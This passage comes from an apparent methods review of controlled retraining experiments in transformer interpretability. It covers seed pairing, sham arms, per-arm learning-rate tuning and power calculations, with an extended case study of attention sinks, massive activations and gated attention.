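Suppose two designs, a0 and a1, both form two induction heads per billion tokens. Both start with a loss of 4, which falls by 0.1 per billion tokens in a0 and by 0.2 in a1. After 10 billion tokens, both have 20 induction heads. If a researcher instead stops each run when its loss reaches 3, a0 stops after 10 billion tokens with 20 heads, and a1 stops after 5 billion tokens with 10. Design a1 then appears to halve the number of induction heads, even though it doesn't change the rate at which they form.

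Matching models on loss can also hide a real effect. If a1 makes induction heads form sooner, and the loss falls because of these heads, then models with equal loss will have similar numbers of induction heads.

The loss is a post-treatment variable, meaning that the treatment, here the architecture, can change it. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn political scientists in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that adjusting for such variables distorts experimental results. Discarding runs that trained badly causes the same problem, because the architecture may affect which runs fail. It is safer to set the number of training tokens in advance, keep every run, and report the internal measure at several checkpoints. A plot of the measure against the loss is still useful as a description.

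### Tune the learning rate for each arm

Two designs may need different learning rates, so training both at the same rate can favour one of them. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, reexamined a task in which a model reads pairs of symbols and must later give the partner of a symbol. Earlier work had concluded that recurrent models can do this only if their internal state is about as large as the sequence is long. In more than 3,000 runs, they found that the state-space model Mamba fails at most learning rates but succeeds in a narrow range that the earlier search had skipped. Much of the architecture's apparent limit therefore came from the tuning, although some recurrent designs still did worse than attention.

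Tuning the learning rate does not always change the conclusion, but a researcher has to try several rates to find out. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) tested models that mix attention and state-space layers on a similar task, and the ranking of the designs mostly held for learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001.

The looped models of Sesodia and colleagues show both possibilities in one experiment. The task was to follow a chain of up to 15 links between 16 nodes and name the node at the end. They trained five seeds per arm at each learning rate:

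| Learning rate | Looped models that solved the task | Ordinary models that solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The difference in performance between the looped and ordinary transformers nearly disappears at the middle rate, so testing only the highest rate would have suggested, wrongly, that ordinary transformers cannot learn the task. Their internal structure still differs at the middle rate. In the looped models, probes can read the nodes along the chain one after another as the computation proceeds. In the ordinary models, probes can read almost none of the nodes until about layer 25 of 32, and then all of them become readable within a few layers.

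The learning rate can also change internal structure directly. *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (2023) reports an attention head that specialised in tracking recursion when the learning rate was high, but not when it was low. If the two arms have different best rates, the rate might explain a difference in structure. Measuring the structure at several rates in each arm helps rule this out, because a difference that appears at every rate where both arms train well probably does not come from the rate.

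Zhai tuned the learning rate on the standard design only and reused it for the new one. This is acceptable for a claim that the new design has a lower loss, since any bias probably favours the standard design. But if the claim is about internal structure, the bias could work for or against it.

If an arm does best at the highest or lowest rate tried, this suggests that the tuning has failed, because a rate outside the range might be better. Failure at something the arm's design can normally do suggests the same. In *Constant-Memory Recall* (2026), a transformer failed to learn 32 pairings in all 33 runs of a search over eleven configurations, although attention models easily solved a similar task in Okpekpe and Orvieto's work. The study sensibly interprets its test of memory efficiency only if the transformer first learns to recall.

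### Share starting weights and data order

Runs that differ only in their seed give different results, and some of this variation is common to both arms if they start from the same weights and read the same text in the same order. Comparing the arms within each seed removes the common part. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds in each arm and ρ is the correlation between the arms, then:

variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

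With ρ = 0.9, the variance is a tenth of what it would be without pairing, so the experiment needs only a tenth as many seeds.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives an example with 3-billion-parameter models, although it changed the data rather than the architecture. Across three seeds, the ordinary model's average benchmark score varied by 0.5 points, while the gain from first training on artificial sequences varied by only 0.2 points, from 1.7 to 1.9.

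Two models trained with the same seed can still start from different weights, as *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* showed. The remedy in that study was to compare the names, shapes and starting values of the weights, then copy the shared ones from one model to the other. Sesodia and colleagues also found that runs with the same seed on different types of graphics processor diverged within a few hundred steps and sometimes ended with different levels of ability. Both models in a pair should therefore be trained on the same type of processor.

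If the change adds a component that has no effect at initialization, all arms should have exactly the same loss before the first training step, and any difference points to a mistake. With grouped-query attention, the key and value matrices have different shapes in the two arms, so the arms can share only some of their initial weights.

### Add a sham arm

A sham arm makes a change of the same kind and size to the architecture but leaves out the feature thought to cause the effect, just as a sham operation in a surgical trial includes everything except the step that is supposed to help. For grouped-query attention, a sham arm could shrink the key and value matrices by the same amount without making heads share them. If circuits become as concentrated in the sham arm as they do under grouped-query attention, sharing is not the reason for the concentration.

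Şahin and colleagues included a control of this type in their experiment on induction heads, ignoring the loss on randomly chosen tokens. Without it, training on fewer tokens could have explained weaker induction heads.

### Fix the internal measure in advance

Researchers can measure most internal structures in many ways. Zhang and colleagues, for example, reported boundaries that separated Llama from Qwen on the fused curve but not on any single signal. A researcher who chooses among several measures after training can easily find one that shows a difference. Researchers should therefore write down the main measure, the test texts, the checkpoint and the analysis before the first run.

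*Constant-Memory Recall* compared two recurrent models, one with a matrix as its memory and one with a vector. It required the matrix model to exceed three times chance accuracy and its advantage over the vector model to be reliably larger than 0.30. Across three seeds, the advantage was 0.966, with a 95% interval from 0.958 to 0.973. The interval reflects variation between training runs rather than between the 4,096 test questions, which is the right choice for a claim about a model's design.

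The measure also has to mean the same thing in both arms. For the grouped-query experiment, the plan should specify ablations that silence the same number of query heads in each arm. To check for noise, the researcher can split the test texts in half and compute the measure on each half. If the two results differ a lot, the measure is too noisy for more seeds to help much.

### Choose the number of seeds

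The number of seeds an experiment needs depends on how much the measure varies between runs of the same design. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 runs of Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Training was mostly stable, and both average accuracy and the linguistic information that probes could read from the models were similar across seeds. But models trained with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5.

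Two of the ten training runs at 410 million parameters were outliers. Their loss jumped during training, and their final accuracy was unusual for that size. None of the 40 smaller models behaved like this. If a fifth of runs are outliers, an experiment comparing two architectures with one independent run each has a 32% chance of producing exactly one outlier (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The researcher could then easily mistake the outlier for an effect of the architecture.

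Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far apart the predictions of these models are. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability. Similarity between seeds went through four phases:

| Training steps | Similarity between seeds |
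|---|---|
| Up to 16 | Almost constant, because every model still gives all tokens similar probabilities |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply as the models learn how common each word is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply as they begin to use context |
| After 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models, but hardly at all in the smallest |

The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they began. Models trained from different seeds differed most on rare words and on content words such as nouns and verbs. An experiment with small models or short runs may therefore find large differences between any two networks. Researchers can account for this by comparing the gap between arms with the gap between seeds within an arm, at the same checkpoint.

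Other internal measures vary much less. *Logic Before Language* (2026) used CKA to compare every pair of layers within a model and found almost the same pattern in three seeds, with an average correlation above 0.99. Noise on one measure is a poor guide to noise on another, so a pilot with a few seeds should come first.

The pilot makes it possible to estimate the minimum detectable effect (MDE), the smallest true difference that an experiment of a given size would usually find. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, use this approximation:

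MDE = 2.9 σ / √n

Here, σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences and n is the number of seeds. The formula gives the difference that the experiment would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. Halving that difference requires four times as many seeds.

A permutation test also requires a minimum number of seeds. If the two arms are equivalent, each paired difference is equally likely to favour either one. With three seeds, all the differences will point the same way a quarter of the time, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.25. With six seeds, it can reach 0.03. Tests that assume a normal distribution can give smaller values, but three seeds are far too few to check that assumption.

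### Repeat the comparison under a second recipe

An effect may depend on the recipe, and one recipe cannot show this. With two recipes, r0 and r1, the interaction is the difference between the two effects of the architecture:

interaction = [Y(a1, r1) − Y(a0, r1)] − [Y(a1, r0) − Y(a0, r0)]

Sesodia and colleagues found an interaction of this kind. When only the final layer's prediction counted towards the loss, as in their usual recipe, the looped models worked through the chain gradually and the ordinary models did not. When predictions from layers 8, 16 and 24 of the ordinary model also counted, two of the five seeds solved the task at the highest learning rate, and both showed a gradual progression. So looping is not necessary for this structure, although it produces it without the extra training signal. They examined only the two successful seeds, which may not represent the change's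 average effect.

The second training recipe should vary the factor most likely to explain the result if the architecture doesn't. For the difference between Qwen2.5 and Pythia, that is probably the amount of training data. Zhai leaves open whether his own proposal works with other optimizers, so a test of it could vary the optimizer.

An interaction is a difference between two effects, so it is harder to measure than a main effect. If the two effects are independent and equally noisy, their difference is about 1.4 times as uncertain as either one. An apparent interaction can also be noise. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the effect on a grammar test changed sign across data mixtures and model sizes. It also changed sign across additional seeds of a single configuration, ranging from −0.3 to +0.9 points. Each recipe therefore needs several seeds.

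### A worked example with 24 runs

Basavaraj and Kumar applied many of these steps to Zhai's proposal to remove the own-value component. Zhai had found that removing it improved average benchmark accuracy by 0.3 to 1.4 points in models with 0.7 to 2.7 billion parameters, but reported no repeated seeds. Zhai argued that attention heads otherwise waste capacity on information the model already has, and Basavaraj and Kumar tested three parts of that argument.

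They first tested how reliable the measurement was. In released models, they removed the own-value component from one head at a time and recorded the change in loss on two separate sets of 64 documents. The correlation between the two sets' rankings of the heads was 0.80 in GPT-2, 0.42 in Pythia-160M and 0.53 in Pythia-410M. By contrast, the alignment between a head's output and its own value had a reliability above 0.99 in all three models.

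In Pythia-160M, the correlation between a head's alignment and the effect of removing the component was only 0.15. Measurement noise would limit even a perfect relationship to a correlation of roughly √(0.419 × 0.994) = 0.65, so the true correlation could be somewhat stronger, perhaps 0.23. In Pythia-410M, the correlation was close to zero even after this adjustment. Strong alignment is therefore a poor guide to which heads would do better without the component.

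Vectors inside a language model often point in similar directions for reasons unrelated to the claim, so Basavaraj and Kumar next measured this background alignment. They used the cosine, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, to compare each output with the token's own value and then with the value of a randomly chosen earlier token. In GPT-2, the cosines were 0.48 and 0.30, respectively. Across nine models with multi-head attention, background alignment accounted for 48–63% of the alignment with the token's own value, and only the remainder is specific to that value.

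This remainder also depends on text length. In GPT-2, it was 24% of the alignment with 64 tokens and 41% with 1,024. A comparison between architectures would have to use the same length for both.

For the retraining itself, they trained models with 50.9 million parameters on 400 million tokens each, with eight seeds in each of three arms:

- The baseline arm used standard attention.
- The own-value arm removed the component along the token's own value. A learned gate in each head controlled how much to remove.
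- The arbitrary-direction arm was the sham. It had the same gates, but removed the component along a random direction that stayed fixed for each head.

All gates started at zero, so the three arms computed the same function before training. Within each seed, the arms also shared starting weights, data order, learning-rate schedule and validation texts. The 24 runs cost $15.58, or about 65 cents each.

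| Comparison | Mean difference in loss (nats) | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-value arm minus baseline | −0.0029 | −0.0040 to −0.0017 | 0.002 |
| Arbitrary-direction arm minus baseline | +0.0011 | −0.0003 to +0.0024 | 0.20 |
| Own-value arm minus arbitrary-direction arm | −0.0040 | not given | 0.002 |

The paired differences between the own-value arm and the baseline had a standard deviation of 0.001773 nats, so the minimum detectable effect is:

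2.9 × 0.001773 / √8 = 0.0018 nats

The observed improvement of 0.0029 nats is about 1.6 times as large. The formula is slightly optimistic for so few seeds. An exact calculation for eight pairs replaces 2.9 with about 3.3 and gives 0.0020 nats, still well below the observed value. With three seeds, the formula gives 0.0030 nats, so the experiment could easily have missed the effect.

The result is good evidence that this change lowers the loss in this setting and that a fixed arbitrary direction does not produce the same benefit. But the effect is tiny. The loss fell by 0.0029 nats, which means the model gives the correct token about 0.3% more probability on average. The runs were also short, with about eight tokens per parameter, compared with more than 140 for Zhai's smallest model. Basavaraj and Kumar had planned a larger test and 12 seeds per arm, but completed neither in full. They also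 used only one recipe, with the same learning-rate schedule for every arm.

The sham is not a perfect match either. Its arbitrary direction is fixed, while the own-value direction changes with every token, so the benefit might come from removing something that varies with the text, whether or not it is the token's own value. Basavaraj and Kumar point out that removing the value of an earlier token would test this. The arms also differ in the strength of the change, because their gates developed differently. The own-value arm removed 14–47% of the component on average, depending on the layer, while the sham arm's gates stayed close to zero or turned negative in the later layers.

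Finally, the outcome measured was the loss, so the experiment supports a claim about performance but does not show whether the change gives the trained model a different internal structure. Measuring some structure in the 24 finished models would take very little additional compute.

### When different architectures behave alike

A controlled retraining can also show that a large architectural change makes little difference. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* compared matched runs of a transformer, Mamba and RWKV by the probability that each model gave to tens of thousands of words in natural sentences. From step 80 of 4,000, the correlation between any two models was at least 0.93, even when their architectures differed.

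All three designs also learned in the same order. Their predictions first followed how common each word is, and later how often it follows the preceding one, two or more words. Since the designs differ so much, the prediction task and the text probably explain this order better than the architecture does.

A high correlation can hide differences between models. Fehlauer and colleagues note that two models can rank words identically while one is much more confident than the other. The runs also covered only about 2 billion tokens. Finally, similar predictions do not imply similar internal structure, since the looped and ordinary transformers that Sesodia and colleagues studied solved the same task with very different intermediate steps.

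The models were also not fully matched, since they ranged from 130 to 169 million parameters and the study kept each design's original training settings where possible. These mismatches are a smaller problem for a finding of similarity than for a finding of difference, because they could easily create a gap between the models but would hide one only if they happened to cancel the effect of the architecture.

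### Changes that come as a package

An architectural change arguably never alters only one thing. Reducing the number of key-value heads, for example, also removes parameters, makes the model faster and may change the best learning rate. If any of these side effects could produce the result, the experiment seems to be confounded in the same way as a comparison between Llama and Qwen.

The objection is partly right, but the two cases differ. Llama and Qwen differ in data and tokenizer because two companies made separate decisions, and nothing about their architectures required this. The lost parameters in the grouped-query arm are a consequence of the change itself. They belong to its effect in the same way that a drug's side effects belong to the effect of prescribing it. If the researcher tunes each arm separately, the experiment estimates:

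E[Y | do(A=a1, learning rate best for a1)] − E[Y | do(A=a0, learning rate best for a0)]

This is a well-defined causal effect, provided the researcher states the change and the tuning procedure. It is also the effect that matters to a developer deciding whether to adopt the design, but it does not show which part of the package is responsible.

Extra arms can separate the effects of some parts of an architectural change. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* compared a 12-layer looped model with two ordinary models, one with equal parameters and one with equal compute. The looped model beat both on simple reasoning tasks, so neither more parameters nor more compute can explain its advantage there. Its perplexity fell between theirs, so whether looping improves prediction depends on whether parameters or compute are held equal. For grouped-query attention, the sham arm with smaller but unshared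 matrices would separate the effect of sharing from that of losing parameters.

A model's speed does not affect what it learns from a fixed number of tokens, so speed matters only if the models being compared get equal training time. Even then, a difference in speed may be due more to the software than to the architecture. In *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026), some variants ran several times slower than a standard network with nearly the same amount of arithmetic, because nobody had written optimised code for them.

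Some parts of an architectural change cannot be separated. No looped model has as many parameters as an ordinary model with the same width and the same number of layer evaluations, so no experiment can measure the effect of looping with everything else equal. The conclusion then has to name the combination of changes that was tested. For the grouped-query test, it might read: "With the same width, depth and data, and with learning rates tuned over the same range, using 2 key-value heads instead of 12 reduced the number of heads that carry the task by [amount] under both recipes."

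## Attention sinks: one phenomenon studied by ablation and by retraining

Many attention heads put much of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. They have ablated sinks in trained models and trained new models with different designs, so sinks are a good case for comparing what the two methods show.

### Sinks, massive activations and softmax

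For each token, a head turns its query–key match scores s into attention weights with a rule called softmax:

weight on token j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_i)

An attention head's weights are always positive and add up to 1. A head that copies repeated sequences may find nothing to copy, but it still has to distribute all of its attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes this attention as a budget that the head must spend. The first token is a convenient target for the unneeded attention, because every later token can attend to it. Its value vector also tends to be close to zero in the middle layers, so a head that attends to it there adds almost nothing to the model's computation.

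Sinks usually occur together with massive activations, a few numbers in the first token's representation that can be thousands of times larger than is typical. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the connection in released Llama and Qwen models:

1. One or two early blocks, mainly feed-forward networks, add huge values to a few coordinates of the first token's representation.
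2. Later layers add their own, much smaller outputs, so the huge values persist until a late layer cancels them.
3. Before each attention layer, normalisation rescales the representation. The huge coordinates dominate the result, which is therefore nearly the same vector whatever the first token was.
4. Each head computes a nearly constant key from this vector. In some heads, most queries match that key better than any other, which produces a sink.

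In each of the seven models they tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first in a text.

Several earlier studies combined these observations into one explanation. Softmax forces heads to put spare attention somewhere, and massive activations make the first token easy to find. If this is right, sinks should disappear when heads have another way to contribute nothing.

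### Removing massive activations from Llama-3-8B

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether massive activations cause sinks in a trained model. They deleted only what the feed-forward network in the first layer of Llama-3-8B adds to the first token. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token at least 30% of its attention on average.

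| Llama-3-8B | Unchanged | Without the contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with a sink, in layers where sinks are strong | 85–100% | 0% |
| Entropy of the representations at its lowest | 0.02 bits | 0.4–0.5 bits |
| Length of the first token's vector compared with other tokens' | about 100 times | at most 2 times |

Entropy here measures how many directions the tokens' representations use. If p_j is the share of their total squared length that lies along direction j, then:

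H = −Σ p_j log p_j

H is zero when every representation lies along a single line. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that massive activations must lower H. Let c be the squared length of the first token's vector divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Then at least c/(c + 1) of the total squared length lies in one direction. If c = 99, that share is at least 99%.

The proof does not cover sinks, and the evidence for them is less consistent. Layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's vector had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy, but only 0.58 with changes in the number of sinks. In some models, sinks also persisted after an ablation prevented the drop in entropy. The ablation therefore shows only that Llama-3-8B, with its existing weights, needs this one contribution to form sinks, not that transformers in general do.

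### A circuit that other models lack

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked out in more detail how the smallest GPT-2 produces its sink. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position in the text, which it adds to the token at that position. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the vector for position 1 into massive activations at three coordinates. The heads' key weights read those coordinates. GPT-2 also adds a learned constant, the query bias, to every query, and this constant matches the resulting key. The term that matters in the score for token j is:

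query bias · (key weights × representation of token j)

This term does not depend on which token is doing the attending, so it raises the score of position 1 for every later token.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the circuit by intervening on 300 texts of 40 tokens each and measuring the average attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first token.

| Intervention | Attention to the first token |
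|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Remove the query bias | 25.1% |
| Replace the vector for position 1 with the one for position 2 | 1.7% |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 28.3% |
| Zero the key weights for the three massive coordinates | 36.7% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 56.3% |
| Erase the first token's identity but keep its position | 56.1% |

The controls in the last two rows support the proposed circuit well. Some interventions left a sizeable sink, so other components must also contribute to it.

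However, each part of the circuit is missing from some other model that has sinks. Many designs, including Llama's, have no query bias. Other researchers have found sinks in transformers without feed-forward networks and in transformers without any position encoding. Training a model without the query bias would therefore probably still produce sinks through another mechanism, although the GPT-2 experiments alone might suggest that leaving it out would prevent them. Ran-Milo and colleagues reach the same conclusion and warn that many design changes intended to prevent sinks may fail for this reason.

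Even so, in both GPT-2 and Llama, the first token gets a nearly constant key that many queries match. The two models may implement the same general scheme with different components. If so, findings about the scheme could generalise even though findings about particular weights do not.

### Training models with gates

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, changed the design before training. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the current token:

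new output = usual output × sigmoid(gate weights × current token's representation)

The head's attention weights still add up to 1, but a gate near 0 means its output has almost no effect. According to the softmax explanation, a head that can turn off its output this way doesn't need an attention sink.

The team compared more than 30 variants of two models: a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, 2.54 billion of them used per token, and an ordinary transformer with 1.7 billion. In the main comparison of 15-billion-parameter models, every variant trained on 400 billion tokens with the same learning-rate schedule. The perplexities (a measure of prediction error) in the table below correspond to those runs.

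| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to the first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for every number in every head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One gate per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Same gates shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Gates on the values, before the head combines them | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
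| Learned gates that ignore the current token | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Gates that cannot go below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The last variant serves as a sham control because its gate has the same form and number of parameters as the most successful gate but can never close. The sink hardly changed, so the added parameters do not explain its disappearance in the other models. Using one gate per head adds only 1.6 million parameters and still reduces attention to the first token to 7.3%.

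Sharing the gates between heads lowered the largest activations by 73% but left 30.1% of attention on the first token. Qiu and colleagues write that this variant does not reduce attention to the first token, although their figures show a fall of about a third. Gating the values shows more clearly that a model can have a substantial sink without massive activations. It lowered the largest activations to 125, close to the level in the nearly sink-free models, while 29.7% of attention still went to the first token.

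Some evidence also suggests that gates take over the function of sinks. In the gated model, closing the gates reduced the average size of the heads' outputs from 0.71 to 0.05. That is close to their size in the model without gates, where heads apparently keep their outputs small by attending to the first token.

Qiu and colleagues report no repeated seeds, but a tenfold reduction is unlikely to be noise. They also found no sink in gated 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Sun and colleagues repeated the test with a different 7-billion-parameter design and measured the share of heads with a sink, using the same 30% threshold as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues. The share was 46.0% without gates, 6.4% with one gate per head and 31.2% with a single gate for all heads. It stayed above 41% with gates that ignored the current token. The agreement with Qiu and colleagues is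 strong evidence that gates cause the reduction. The 46.0% of heads and 46.7% of attention are different quantities, and are close only by coincidence.

Rizwan and colleagues did not find a clear effect of gates on attention sinks in models with about one million parameters. The average sink was 31.6% without gates and 26.1% with them, but results varied widely across the three seeds without gates (45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%). The gates were also still mostly open after 1,500 training steps, with an average value of 0.686, so the experiment was probably too short to test the mechanism that works in larger models.

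### Varying the heads

Sun and colleagues also varied the size and number of attention heads. Their baseline model had the dimensions of Llama-2-7B, including 32 heads of size 128 per layer, and was trained on web text. They changed one setting at a time and kept the others, including the learning rate, the same. They do not report repeating any run with a different random seed. They give the training length as 100 billion tokens, but the settings they list (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) come to only 10 billion.

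Reducing the head size while keeping 32 heads also makes the attention layer narrower. In another set of runs, the number of heads increased as their size decreased, so the layer's width (head size times number of heads) stayed at 4,096.

| Head size | Heads with a sink, 32 heads per layer | Heads with a sink, total width of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 11.0% (512 heads) |
| 16 | 9.8% | 30.8% (256 heads) |
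| 32 | 27.9% | 41.1% (128 heads) |
| 64 | 37.7% | 44.1% (64 heads) |
| 128 | 46.0% | 46.0% (32 heads) |
| 256 | not tested | 52.1% (16 heads) |

Sun and colleagues explain the increase geometrically. A larger head has more dimensions for separating the first token's key from the other keys, so it can give the first token a much higher score.

They also conclude that the number of heads matters little, because going from 8 to 32 heads of size 128 raised the share only from 37.1% to 46.0%. This does not hold for small heads. With heads of size 16, going from 32 to 256 raised the share from 9.8% to 30.8%. Some of the increase in the middle column therefore comes from the total width of the attention layer rather than the size of each head.

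The percentage of heads that are sinks also depends on the design, as the removal counts for grouped-query attention do. With 512 small heads per layer, 11.0% is about 56 sink heads, while 46.0% of 32 heads is about 15. The model with small heads therefore has more sink heads in total, even though each head is less likely to form a sink. Reporting the average share of attention that goes to the first token, as Qiu and colleagues do, would make the comparison easier to interpret.

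Without runs repeated across seeds, the effects of changing the training recipe give a rough idea of which differences to take seriously. Changing the learning rate produced values from 18.6% to 51.5%, and doubling the training tokens raised the share to 63.3%. The difference between 46.0% and 52.1% could easily come from a learning rate that suits one design better. The smallest heads had values of 4.1% and 11.0%, lower than any produced by changing the learning rate, weight decay, optimizer settings or training length, so head size probably has a substantial effect.

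### The same architecture with and without sinks

In one set of experiments, Sun and colleagues varied which positions in a text counted towards the loss, although they call this a test of context length.

| Positions that counted | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–256 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1–4,096 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024–4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 2,048–4,096 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

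Sinks nearly vanished when the model was never trained to predict tokens early in a text. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, because a head can ignore distant text by attending to the first token instead. That is plausible, but they measured sinks in every model on texts of 64 tokens, and the models in the last two rows were never trained to predict tokens at those positions. Sinks might still exist at later positions in these models, which could be checked without further training.

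Rizwan and colleagues made a similar change. When the training loss counted only the answer at the end of each text, the sink in their small models fell from 31.6% to 4.9%, with all three seeds between 4.6% and 5.1%. They conclude that the training objective, not the architecture, produces the sink, but this goes too far because a sink may require both. Changing only the objective removed most of the sink in their experiment, but so did changing only the architecture in the experiments with gates. Their results support the narrower conclusion that an ordinary softmax transformer does not develop strong sinks under every training objective.

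### Where ablation gives the wrong prediction

Sun and colleagues trained a model with extra attention layers in place of the feed-forward networks. The ablation of Llama-3-8B might suggest that such a model would have no sinks. They also trained models with changes to normalisation, the other component that links massive activations to sinks.

| Design | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
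|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Attention layers instead of feed-forward networks | 73.9% | 637 | 10.8 |
| Additional normalisation of each block's output | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| A bounded function instead of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |

The model without feed-forward networks had sinks in more of its heads than any other model in the study. This does not contradict the ablation, because Llama-3-8B learned to mark the first token with a feed-forward network and its heads adapted to that marker, while a model trained without feed-forward networks learns to mark the first token in some other way. Sinks do not depend on massive activations either, since they remained when the two changes to normalisation shrank those activations by 86% and 96%.

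Ablation can also exaggerate how useful sinks are. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) weakened the sink in Qwen3-4B by masking dimensions of the first token's representation (setting them to zero) before attention. Masking a tenth of the dimensions slightly improved the average score on five benchmarks, from 64.4 to 64.9, but masking all of them reduced it to 37.9. They conclude that weakening sinks is better than eliminating them. But when they fine-tuned the model with all the dimensions masked, the average recovered to 62.2. The nearly sink-free models that Qiu and colleagues trained predicted text better than the ordinary model. So most of the damage from the ablation probably occurs because the other weights had adapted to the first token's representation.

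### Disagreement about the cause

Shi and colleagues also argue that softmax does not cause sinks, which they attribute to different representations collapsing into one. In Qwen3-4B, massive activations first appear in the feed-forward network of layer 7. From then on, the first token's representation points in almost the same direction for every text, and strong sinks follow in layer 8.

The collapse may well explain how heads in Qwen3-4B single out the first token, but softmax could still be the reason that training produces the collapse. The order of events is also less clear than the argument requires. Shi and colleagues observe a sink in layer 7 itself, where attention runs before the feed-forward network, and they attribute it to a fixed direction that the representation already had.

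Retraining experiments suggest that softmax plays some role in attention sinks. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work that replaced softmax with attention weights that need not add up to 1, which showed promise in reducing sinks. However, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found first-token sinks in the middle layers of GPT OSS, a model released by OpenAI, even though each of its heads has a built-in option that absorbs spare attention. Sinks may therefore do more than absorb spare attention. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that the built-in option cannot entirely replace the first token because it has no value vector and so cannot supply a constant output.

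In Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, the answer to whether massive activations cause sinks depends on the architecture. Li held the three largest coordinates at a fixed value throughout three trained models and measured attention to the first token:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 67.5% | 4.9% |
| GPT-2 | 54.7% | 55.0% |
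| Pythia-410M | 64.0% | 71.3% |

Fixing three random coordinates had almost no effect in Llama-3-8B. Li attributes the difference from GPT-2 and Pythia to normalisation and position encoding. Llama uses a simplified normalisation, which does not subtract the mean, and applies rotary position encoding to each entire query and key. GPT-2 and Pythia use standard layer normalisation. GPT-2 uses learned position vectors, and Pythia applies rotary encoding to only part of each query and key.

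This claim about architecture is based on three released models. Llama-3-8B is also about 20 times as large as Pythia-410M and was trained on different data, so size or training could explain the difference equally well. The experiment used only eight texts, and the intervention greatly increased the loss in all three models.

Other ablations suggest that the type of intervention matters too. In GPT-2, Ran-Milo and colleagues weakened the sink by setting the key weights for three coordinates to zero. Li fixed the same three coordinates, but the sink did not weaken. This may be because Li's change comes before normalisation. With the huge values gone, normalisation enlarges the first token's other coordinates, and these might sustain the sink. In Pythia-410M, sinks generally weakened when Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues limited the size of the massive activations, whereas Li found no reduction.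 Each conflict arises within a single model, so a difference between architectures cannot explain it.

### What retraining has not resolved

The retraining experiments show that some design changes remove most sinks. The evidence is strongest for gates that depend on the current token and differ between heads, because these gates had large effects in two separate studies.

But the experiments do not show how sinks form in an ordinary model. Training may create massive activations because heads need somewhere to put spare attention. Or massive activations may form for another reason, such as supplying the model with a constant, and heads may then use them. Gates would reduce sinks in either case, because they give heads an alternative to sinks and also shrink massive activations. The models with altered normalisation show that sinks can form in another way, but they may not form that way in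 ordinary training.

Checkpoints from ordinary training have not so far distinguished between these possibilities. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues examined Pythia models at steps 1, 1,000, 2,000 and several later points, and found that sinks, massive activations and low entropy had all appeared by about step 1,000. Checkpoints between steps 1 and 1,000 might show which appears first, but it could appear first without causing the others.

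A better test would keep the ordinary design and intervene during training, as Chen and colleagues did with grammatical attention in BERT. One arm would penalise large activations from the start. If sinks still formed at the usual time without massive activations, ordinary models would not need massive activations to start forming sinks. Another arm would penalise attention to the first token. If massive activations still formed when the model could not use sinks, they would not require spare attention. Each arm would need several seeds, since sinks varied widely between seeds in the small models that Rizwan and colleagues trained.

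## Hierarchical grammar: how retraining divided the credit between architecture, data and objective

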